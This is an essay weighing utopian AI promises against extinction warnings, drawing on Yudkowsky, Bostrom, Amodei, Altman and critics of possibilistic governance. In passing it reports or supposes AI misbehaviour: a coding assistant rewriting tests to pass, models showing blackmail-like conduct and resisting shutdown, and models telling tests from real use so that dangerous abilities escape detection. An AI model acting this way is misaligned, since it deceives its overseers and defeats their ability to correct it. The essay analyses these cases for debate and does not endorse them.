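# Are Utopian Promises About AI as Speculative as Warnings of Extinction?

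## What are the two kinds of claim, and what makes a claim speculative?

People who argue about how fast to build artificial intelligence, and how tightly to regulate it, often appeal to what it might do in the future. Some warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world away from humanity. Others hope that it will end disease, ageing or scarcity. Critics, many of them in critical security studies (the study of how things come to count as security threats, and how that affects politics), object that people who give these warnings want governments to act on a mere possibility. The same objection may apply to the hopes. The answer depends on what each side claims and on what people mean by "speculative", a word they use for several different complaints.

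In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, everyone will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how smarter-than-human AI might behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replied that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. He thinks a superintelligence could change that by finding cures for all diseases and therapies that rejuvenate the old and the sick. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

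The two slogans match in wording more than in content. In the warning, everyone dies at once and nobody comes after, whereas in Bostrom's reply people die one at a time, mostly of age and illness, and their children carry on. Read literally, his sentence is hardly speculative, since human mortality is about as well established as anything can be. The speculative part is the implied promise that people may stop dying of age and disease if somebody builds superintelligence.

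An extinction warning is a claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, offered as a reason to slow, regulate or stop its development. A utopian promise is a claim that advanced AI could bring vast benefits, such as the end of disease or scarcity, offered as a reason to build it fast. "Utopian" refers to the size of the benefit, so a utopian promise may turn out to be true.

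Most extinction warnings involve misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. On a small scale, a coding assistant trained to write programs that pass tests might rewrite the tests instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently capable systems to develop goals that conflict with human ones, and humanity to lose the conflict. Their claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, and they add that people can still prevent it. The benefits Bostrom promises are also conditional, because they depend on the transition going well.

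Both claims also rest on the capability premise, the assumption that AI will soon match or exceed the best human experts. (Assuming that AI will reach superintelligence is a stronger version of this premise.) Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that if progress tapers off before superintelligence, then superintelligence won't kill everyone. In that case it won't cure everyone either. The two claims differ on whether people will keep control of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving, and that people have a 75% chance of making it do what they intend if it does. The full promise can then be at most 45% likely (0.60 × 0.75), and extinction through misalignment at most 15% (0.60 × 0.25). Halving the 60% halves both ceilings. Halving the 75% instead cuts the promise's ceiling to 22.5% and raises the warning's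 to 37.5%. Doubts about capability therefore lower both ceilings in proportion, while doubts about control lower the ceiling for the promise and raise it for the warning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they fault for treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and say that this view does not understate its impact.

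### Who makes the claims

Those who warn include some of the field's most decorated scientists. According to the magazine New Humanist, hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter in 2023 urging the world to take AI-driven extinction as seriously as nuclear war or pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% if governments do not regulate it strongly. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was 5%, but this was for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. These figures measure different things, though they circulate as if they were equivalent. Sources can also differ on what a single person's estimate refers to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25%. New Humanist applies it to things going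 "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, applies it to AI destroying humanity, a much narrower outcome.

The promises come largely from companies and investors, though scientists and philosophers make them as well. Often the same people make both the promises and the warnings. Anthropic is the clearest case, because in October 2026 it filed to sell public shares and had to describe its future in writing. On its page for investors, Anthropic wrote that AI, "if managed well", could greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Nolan found a warning in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In their letter to shareholders, the founders combined the two, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill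 as well as good", as quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

How much weight the company gave to the warning is open to dispute. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document, and called them the wildest in the history of such filings. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was playing the danger down. Both can be right, because most of those pages deal with other matters, such as computing contracts, key staff and a dispute with the Pentagon. US rules require a company selling shares to disclose its risks, as Ortutay notes, and Anthropic was raising money to keep building AI. Its sentence about humanity has the content of an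 extinction warning but does not include the usual request to slow down.

Others have moved from one claim towards the other. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015 but has since sounded more hopeful. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was an early warning about the dangers, but he has since called superintelligence "the big unlock" in an interview with New Humanist.

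### Four senses of "speculative"

The mildest complaint about a claim is that **nobody has ever observed the event**. This applies equally to human extinction and the end of disease. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation either, but astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often such asteroids arrive. An event can therefore have a usable probability even if no one has seen it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the risk of extinction from AI below that of an asteroid strike. He was comparing a risk that astronomers can estimate from counts with one that nobody can estimate that way.

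A more serious complaint is that **there is no frequency from which to compute a probability**, even where the event, or something like it, may well have happened. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. These observations can't be used to calculate how often far more capable systems would do the same and succeed, because no such systems have existed. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about the warnings and describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". An estimate of how likely AI is to end all disease would have no better record of past cases to draw on.

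Some claims are speculative because **nobody can test them before the event**. The other complaints apply to a new drug before its first trial, since no one has seen it cure anybody and it has no track record. This one doesn't, because researchers can test the drug on a few hundred patients before doctors rely on it. Adler suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "one-strike-and-you’re-out". Engineers usually learn from their failures, but a failure here might leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems help only as far as those systems resemble the later ones and behave normally while being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that existential risks are "necessarily somewhat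 speculative", since by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late.

Finally, a claim may **depend on a long chain of assumptions**. The Moon landing of July 1969 required launch, the flight to the Moon, lunar orbit, descent and the return all to work, and no one had ever landed there. But NASA had flown nearly all of those stages on earlier missions, so by then the length of the chain was much less of a worry. A long chain weakens a claim most when people cannot test each assumption separately, which is why critics so often raise this complaint together with the previous one.

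### How a chain multiplies

The promise that AI will end disease can be divided into five steps: AI surpasses the best medical researchers, it does what its makers intend, it finds treatments for the illnesses people have not yet been able to cure, those treatments succeed in trials, and health systems deliver them to everyone. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. A warning of extinction can also be divided into five steps: somebody builds superintelligence, they use methods like today's, its aims conflict with human ones, nobody corrects it in time, and it prevails. The same probabilities at each step give the same totals.

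These percentages are invented, and the arithmetic mainly shows how easily the answer changes. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a step like "nobody corrects it in time" deserves 80% or 50%, and across five steps that choice makes a tenfold difference. The number of steps is also up to whoever draws the chain. Splitting the same story into ten steps and leaving each at 80% lowers the total to about 11%. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but this is easy to forget when trying to make a claim look far-fetched. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If a second, independent route also had a 33% chance, the chance that at least one of them works out would be about 55%.

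In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates did a calculation of this sort for catastrophe from out-of-control AI and got about 1.6%. Bates spends most of the essay cautioning about such figures, arguing that the average misleads when the probability of a link could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In another invented case, the risk is 0.1% in nine possible worlds out of ten and 50% in the tenth. The average is then about 5%, which is not the true risk in any of them.

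### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks whether the promises are as speculative as the warnings may be asking whether the two are equally uncertain, whether they deserve equally hard scrutiny, or whether they should count equally in a decision. These questions need separate answers.

Whether utopian promises and extinction warnings are equally uncertain depends on the evidence, and the answer may differ between senses of "speculative". Cures can arrive one disease at a time, so researchers can check each as it comes. Extinction would not happen in stages that they could check in the same way, although some of the behaviour that might lead to it can appear early.

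Two claims can deserve equal scrutiny even if one is much more uncertain, because scrutiny is how we find that out. Someone who asks a forecaster of extinction to list the steps that lead there, and to name what would count against them, can ask the same of a forecaster of abundance, though one may answer much better than the other.

How much a claim should weigh in a decision also depends on the stakes. Rain and brake failure might each have a 5% chance of happening, but only the risk of brake failure is a reason to leave the car at home. With AI, the stakes depend partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, a delay that lets today's patients die is a very great harm. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later, extinction matters far more. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his model for weighing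 the two claims together. Some arguments rely so heavily on the stakes that likelihood hardly matters. This is possibilistic reasoning, which means deciding by what could happen and how much it would matter instead of by how likely it is.

Uncertainty alone does not settle which policy is right. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argued that if forecasts of AI risk are unreliable, so is a confident claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. He added that he did not think restricting AI was clearly correct either. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

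## What do critics object to in governing by mere possibility?

Critics of possibilistic reasoning relied mostly on two examples, terrorism and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 by reading the year as 1900. The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), complains that officials increasingly ask how bad a disaster could be when they should ask how likely it is. The geographer Louise Amoore, in *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), and the security scholars Aradau and Van Munster, in *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011), study the same habit, mostly in counter-terrorism.

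Critics disagree about what is wrong with governing by mere possibility. Furedi objects to precaution itself. He thinks that people in the West live unusually safe lives, that humanity knows a good deal about the world, and that dread of the unknown makes people undervalue evidence and distrust new technology. The security scholars care less about whether officials exaggerate a danger than about how acting on it affects politics, including who comes under surveillance and who gets to decide. A reviewer for Society and Space even regretted that Aradau and van Munster left readers to judge the ethics of governing this way. Proof that a danger is real would therefore answer much of Furedi's objection but do little to address the scholars' concern.

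Together, these writers and those who have applied their ideas to AI raise six objections. Each can be used to test a claim about the future.

### 1. Possibility replaces probability

Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting and killing 1,000 people, while a new virus has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. The expected toll is ten deaths from the dam and one from the virus, so an assessor would repair the dam. Someone who looks only at the worst outcomes would prepare for the virus. Furedi thinks this second habit is spreading. People start by asking what could go wrong and often end up treating the answer as likely.

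Amoore finds that governments now respond to "low probability, high consequence" events, such as terrorist attacks, floods and market collapses, however unlikely they are. *Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011), an article that later became a chapter of her book, shows how this works at a border. It draws on interviews with people behind the UK's e-Borders programme, whose software combined details of a journey into rules. A traveller who bought a ticket in cash, chose a certain meal and took a certain route might be sent for an extra search. The designers wanted combinations that would let a guard act under uncertainty, and were not looking for causes. Borrowing from the philosopher Brian Massumi, Amoore describes this kind of pre-emption as indifferent to whether the feared event ever happens.

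The sociologist Lee Clarke, whom Furedi quotes as an opponent, defends thinking about the worst. Clarke (2005) objects in *Worst Cases* that people have come to equate probabilistic thinking with reason. Airline passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, he says in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, but they also know that the flight would probably end in disaster if something went badly wrong in mid-air. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he adds that large disasters do not give us a meaningful statistical distribution. He wants possibilistic thinking to complement probability without ignoring likelihood, and proposes conceptual tools to keep it disciplined.

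Some of Clarke's examples involve risks whose likelihood people roughly knew. Life insurers have mortality tables, and engineers had predicted the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. These examples show that it is foolish to ignore a terrible outcome in such cases, but they are less help with events that have no record at all, which are the cases that most need his argument.

Still, someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and multiplies that by the loss is assessing risk probabilistically, however weak the basis for the 5%. One of Furedi's own opening examples is also a probability estimate. He cites a panel that told the US Congress in 2008 that a biological attack on the country was likely by 2013. That may have been a bad estimate, but it was more than a bare "what if". The objection applies in full only to people whose advice would stay the same if the estimated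 chance fell a thousandfold.

### 2. The claim cannot be shown false

When asked in February 2002 whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, answered that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi notes that Greenpeace researchers made much the same argument about environmental harm. He objects that people who reason this way can treat missing evidence as a sign of hidden danger, and then no search could count against their claim.

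Rumsfeld's maxim is a fair warning after a poor search, but a bad excuse for dismissing the results of a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would find them 80% of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance drops to about 17% (0.10 / 0.60). If they would have found the weapons only 10% of the time, the chance only drops to about 47%.

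Warnings also become hard to test when people heed them. Furedi reports that before 2000 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of companies would suffer a critical software failure, and that a Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States. The international effort to prevent such failures cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Furedi treats the episode as a costly delusion, but the New Year could have been quiet either because the danger was exaggerated or because the repairs worked. Comparing organisations that had repaired a lot with those that had repaired little would help to show which, but Furedi does not make that comparison. He relies partly on the commentator Larry Seltzer, who suspected a lot of deception for the sake of consulting fees but also thought that many experienced people with no money at stake sincerely believed in the problem.

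Amoore describes a subtler way for a system to avoid ever being wrong. One border rule flagged travellers whose one-way ticket somebody else had bought less than five days before departure. It kept producing false alarms on ski routes, because insurers were flying injured skiers home. The designers could then add flight routes to the rule. She argues that such false alarms never count as errors, since they only help to refine the next version. Correcting the rule is reasonable in itself, but her criticism is strongest where nobody also checks how many flagged travellers turn out to be dangerous.

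When officials have no records to draw on, Aradau and Van Munster write, they can try to know a catastrophe in advance through conjecture or imagination. In conjecture, analysts build an explanation out of details that look insignificant, as a detective does. To imagine a disaster, officials stage one that has not happened so that participants can feel what it would be like, and the US Department of Homeland Security has enlisted science-fiction writers to help. According to Society and Space, this shifts the search for knowledge from the probable to the possible and from the true to the plausible. An exercise that reveals a hospital has too few beds still cannot show that the attack was never going to come.

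In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this objection to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, a term that covers extinction and other permanent, drastic losses of humanity's future, and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that the futures these papers describe can be neither proven nor disproven, so readers can only judge how plausible they are. They also borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that people begin an argument with an "if" and soon forget it. The criticism is fair for a scenario as a whole, but some of the scenario's steps may still be testable. A forecaster who can name a finding that would lower her estimate has at least partly met the objection.

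### 3. Urgency cuts debate short

President Bush said of Iraq in October 2002 that "we cannot wait for the final proof" because that proof might be a mushroom cloud. His government's security strategy likewise held that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction. Furedi quotes the political theorist David Runciman's criticism that people who argue this way claim to be evaluating risks, yet insist that some risks are not worth weighing.

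Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, trace the hurry to four linked ideas: no level of risk is acceptable, planners should assume the worst case, the damage would be irreversible, and the burden of proof falls on the suspect. Britain acted on the last idea when it held terrorism suspects indefinitely in Belmarsh prison. Because the prisoners had to prove themselves harmless, Aradau and van Munster write, it hardly mattered whether the evidence was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something weightier. Officials were making decisions that would normally belong to courts, which the two scholars call a "politics of speed".

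Critics also think that facts become less effective as criticism. The sociologist Charles Tilly pointed out that attacks on the scale of 9/11 take so much money and training that smaller groups cannot easily repeat them. Such an argument does little to persuade a leader who has already admitted he is uncertain. Tony Blair defended his decision on Iraq by asking whether people would prefer him to act "even if it turns out to be wrong".

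Sometimes, though, the deadline is real. It also matters what the speaker wants done quickly. Bush was arguing for a war, which nobody could undo, whereas people who call for a pause in AI development want more time before a step that may be irreversible. They could still push through a badly drafted law in a panic. In *Precaution against Terrorism*, Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener accept that policymakers should consider worst cases but warn that acting on those alone can create new dangers. They want officials to assess all the risks that a measure would reduce or increase. They noted that the United States already had a way to review health and environmental precautions like this, but not counter-terrorism measures. An urgent demand looks more reasonable if its supporters accept such a review and if people could reverse the measure later.

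### 4. Authority passes to those who claim to see the future

When nobody can calculate a danger, somebody still has to decide what to do about it, and others may find that decision hard to challenge. In Amoore's account of the border, software designers, immigration staff and counter-terrorism officers settle the rules among themselves, down to the right age range for spotting drug mules. The guard at the desk sees a score or a coloured flag, not the hunches and prejudices behind the rule, and a traveller has little chance to answer them. After the London bombings of July 2005, Blair asked for a trial of the system to cover flights from Pakistan, and British citizens of Pakistani origin became targets for the software.

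*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) extends this worry to existential risk. Hobson was working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The paper responds to the scholar Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity's survival a goal of security policy. Security scholars would call this securitisation, presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

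Hobson and Corry object that Sears and others blur the difference between a threat and a risk. An army massing on the border is a threat because it is close and anyone can see how it would do harm. A risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, such as wide access to the equipment for making viruses. Such conditions exist in many places and have no obvious end, so if governments respond with powers meant for repelling an invasion, those powers may have no obvious end either. Hobson and Corry point to Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet and to policing before anyone has done anything. They fear that existential security could end up in the hands of "a global security elite" that extends existing hierarchies. They do not report that any such elite has taken these powers, so their own argument also rests partly on what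 is merely possible.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Government texts that described threats tended to name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while those that described risks tended to recommend monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Hobson and Corry expect this language to spread security powers more widely, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that it can keep AI within ordinary policymaking. The disagreement remains open because the 25 texts cannot show which powers institutions would take in a crisis.

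Clarke offers a different reply, because he thinks about worst cases and still distrusts central authority. "Command and control of disaster doesn't work," he says in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*. He would move resources to the local level, since the first person to help in an office fire is usually whoever sits at the next desk. This approach suits floods and fires better than AI. Neighbours can't do much about a superintelligence, and governments would have to enforce any limit on training one. Anyone who proposes such a limit should be able to say who would hold that power and how others could contest its use or take it away.

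### 5. Present problems lose attention

On 25 December 2009 somebody tried to bomb a transatlantic flight. The usual explanation was that the authorities had failed to connect information in their passenger data. Amoore points to their simpler failure to notice a name already on a watchlist. She argues that officials are so absorbed in searching for unknown future threats that they rarely notice the warnings they already have. Aradau and van Munster saw something similar in counter-terrorism exercises. According to *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?*, a summary of their research from the Danish institute DIIS, these exercises often amount to managing exits, surveillance and crowds. Planners who think this way pay less attention to how attacks come about and what causes them.

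Critics say that governing AI by mere possibility neglects problems that people already face and that deserve the effort more. Bareis and colleagues list several of these problems, including the monopoly power of big technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes further and calls the extinction thesis primarily an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and the extreme concentration of computing power.

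Warnings of extinction distract from present harms only if they draw away attention that people would otherwise have given to those harms. Limited attention alone doesn't show this, since it means only that every topic competes with every other. A review of papers on existential risk can't show it either, because such papers will be about existential risk. One would need to compare what legislators, journalists or funders did about present harms before and after the warnings became prominent.

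*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies to a closely related argument, that people should work on human frailty instead of doomsday scenarios. A good reason to spend money on one does not show that the other needs none, and defenders of the argument would have to explain why society cannot do both. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents could expose a discriminatory system as well as one that evades control. The objection is most convincing when critics can identify a particular warning that has taken staff, money or legislative time from a particular problem.

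### 6. Talk of "humanity" hides who gains and who pays

Hobson and Corry are concerned about how the word "humanity" is used, even though it would accurately describe the victims if AI killed everyone. People with power have often decided who counted as human and excluded others as "savages". Speaking of one humanity facing one danger can also hide that some people produce far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it. The resulting measures may then serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

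The definition of existential risk makes this more than a quarrel over a word. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, criticise what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, which they say dominates the study of such risks. Scholars who take this approach define existential risk by the loss of a very large amount of value, and not by extinction. Suppose that humanity survives for millions of years in modest comfort but never develops the technology to spread beyond Earth. On a definition of this kind, that could count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody has died early. Protecting humanity then partly means protecting one particular idea of a good future, which many living people may not share. Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that affect such people, and how they can prevent others from using imagined catastrophes to justify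 dangerous actions. (Theirs is a rare case in which this critique turns on a hoped-for future as well as a feared one.)

Some critics point to the commercial interests involved in governing by possibility. Furedi writes of "fear entrepreneurs" and notes that companies selling repairs for the millennium bug were among the loudest in raising the alarm. Amoore describes how people who designed software to detect casino and insurance fraud became a resource for homeland security. A seller's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false.

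Extinction is also unusual among disasters because nobody could profit from it for long, but efforts to prevent it could benefit some people and burden others. A limit on advanced AI might protect established companies from new competitors, or make poorer countries wait longer for useful tools, even if its supporters sincerely wanted to save everyone. A sound warning made on behalf of humanity can still leave out who would bear such burdens and whether they had any say.

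## How do imagined benefits move money and law?

In December 2004 an American official told a conference that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, could feed the hungry, eradicate diseases and enable the blind to see, and that trying to halt the research would therefore be unethical. Joly quotes the speech in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* as an example of how people use a promised future to win support for a technology. The critics of governing by possibility mostly studied feared futures, but hoped-for ones also affect what people fund and forbid.

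### From promise to obligation

Sociologists of expectations study how beliefs about a future technology change what people do now. Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises into requirements, and later writers have described the steps in this process.

A promise first has to attract attention. Joly thinks it does so when it describes a solution to a problem people already consider urgent and comes from somebody they find credible. Specialists usually have to support it early, since a promise they dismiss will not survive opposition elsewhere.

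*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague picture of a possible world leads people to specify what the technology must do. Those requirements give them a project to fund, and the project gets a "protected space" in which to develop.

Funding creates obligations, since a laboratory that accepts a grant must produce results and a company that raises capital must answer to its investors. Van Lente and colleagues, quoted in Nerlich (2017), write that expectations help in "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

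By this stage the promised future can look unavoidable because the alternatives have fallen behind. Suppose two ways of reducing crop losses look equally good and a government funds only one. Fifteen years later the funded method has skilled staff, suppliers and published results, while the other has almost nothing. A fair comparison will now favour the funded method, whichever was better at the start. Joly thinks something like this happened when agricultural researchers committed to genetically modified crops and neglected ecological methods.

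He compares the process to a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money, causing it to fail. The comparison fits some parts of a promise better than others. If enough investors believe that AI needs enormous data centres, companies will build them, but belief won't make a drug work. Borup and Konrad observe that expectations sometimes collapse suddenly and later grow again, with similar or new content.

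The amount of money behind a promise is therefore poor evidence that the promise is true. But none of this shows that a promise is false, since a sound one would attract money in the same way.

### Promises without a due date

Ordinary hype about a product fades if the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, lasts much longer. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean long-running promises to transform civilisation that leave so much uncertain that people can hardly check them now.

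The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. On the question of what AGI is, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat it as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. But a company could reach that figure with a very popular product that fell short of human abilities, or fail to reach it with a machine that exceeded them.

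Predicted dates can be just as vague. Sam Altman wrote in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that superintelligence might be possible "in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that a future of this kind is near enough to make investors and lawmakers hurry, yet too far off to hold the forecaster to account. Such a future also suits venture capitalists, who fund risky young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, and who often encourage founders to overpromise.

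The paper is persuasive about definitions and dates, but AI progress in 2026 has made its premise that AGI is technically infeasible much harder to defend. Some of the promises also have due dates. In June 2025, Altman expected that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and AI systems have since proved new theorems. Because the paper relies on public statements, it can show what company leaders said but not which investors invested because of it.

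### What Amodei and Altman promised

The most detailed promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. He guesses that once it exists, biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

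His list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

Amodei does give an argument for the speed, though. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for editing. Amodei reasons that if a lack of talent holds discovery back, adding much more talent could raise the rate tenfold.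 But he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals would still grow at their own pace.

His case for a longer life is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so he says another doubling would be "on trend". But he notes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Slowing ageing is a different task, so the past trend is weak evidence that anyone can do it.

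Amodei thinks the bureaucracy around clinical trials causes needless delay, although he attributes much of the slowness to the need to test drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. An official could accept that argument about trials without believing anything about powerful AI. Amodei does not use the essay to oppose rules for AI itself. He writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a good future, so his essay fits poorly with the usual picture of a utopian promise as a demand for speed.

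Altman writes more briefly and calls more directly for building. In "Three Observations" (9 February 2025), he wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". In "The Gentle Singularity" (10 June 2025), he wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. A year later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised faster economic growth and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

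Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's essay. The title refers to sociotechnical imaginaries, shared and institutionally backed visions of a desirable future that people hope to reach through technology. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

- Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei says he dislikes company leaders who talk like prophets.
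- Each presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences and sums up years of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- Each admits that there are risks without letting them disturb the forecast.
- Each says almost nothing about his company's commercial interests while describing a future that such companies would have to build.

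Two rivals have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the pattern comes partly from the position their companies occupy.

The point about history is easy to confirm, since Amodei writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. The point about risks and limits is harder to accept. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, and they lower his forecast, but Barkett reads them mainly as a way of making optimism look calculated. If Amodei's long list of caveats and Altman's single sentence both count as the same move, almost any essay would. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

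Altman's later writing only partly fits the pattern. He and Pachocki say that a good future "will not happen automatically", and they want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. But in April 2026 Fortune reported that critics called OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

### From promise to money

Altman's "Abundant Intelligence", posted on 23 September 2025, uses AI's possible benefits to argue for building more computing infrastructure. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on Earth a tutor. With too little computing, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He did not explain why 10 gigawatts might be enough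 to cure cancer, or why more computing is what researchers need to find a cure. Amodei, who trained in biology, puts more weight on slow experiments and poor data as obstacles.

Altman made the economic case in "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

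That conclusion requires very large gains in value, because intelligence rises only with the logarithm of resources. Suppose each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before. If one step costs $10 billion, the next costs $100 billion and the one after that $1 trillion. Unless costs fall, the spending pays off only if each step is worth about ten times as much as the last. Altman cites measured scaling laws as evidence for the logarithm, and a 150-fold drop in the price of running OpenAI's models between early 2023 and mid-2024 as evidence of falling costs. He gives no figures for the social value of greater intelligence, on which his conclusion depends.

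Investors nevertheless committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves describes this as the largest funding round a private technology company had ever held, and also points to Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure supports capability, and capability may raise productivity (F → I → C → P). The productivity people expect next year then determines how much finance they provide this year. If the returns come late, companies are left with debts and share prices that were based on getting those returns on time.

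In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar writes that the company bases its investments on evidence such as revenue, usage and customers' commitments, and that its models reach more than a billion active users. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the spending is based only on essays. Friar also says that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while demand changes much faster. Evidence about today's customers therefore cannot settle how much to build for 2029.

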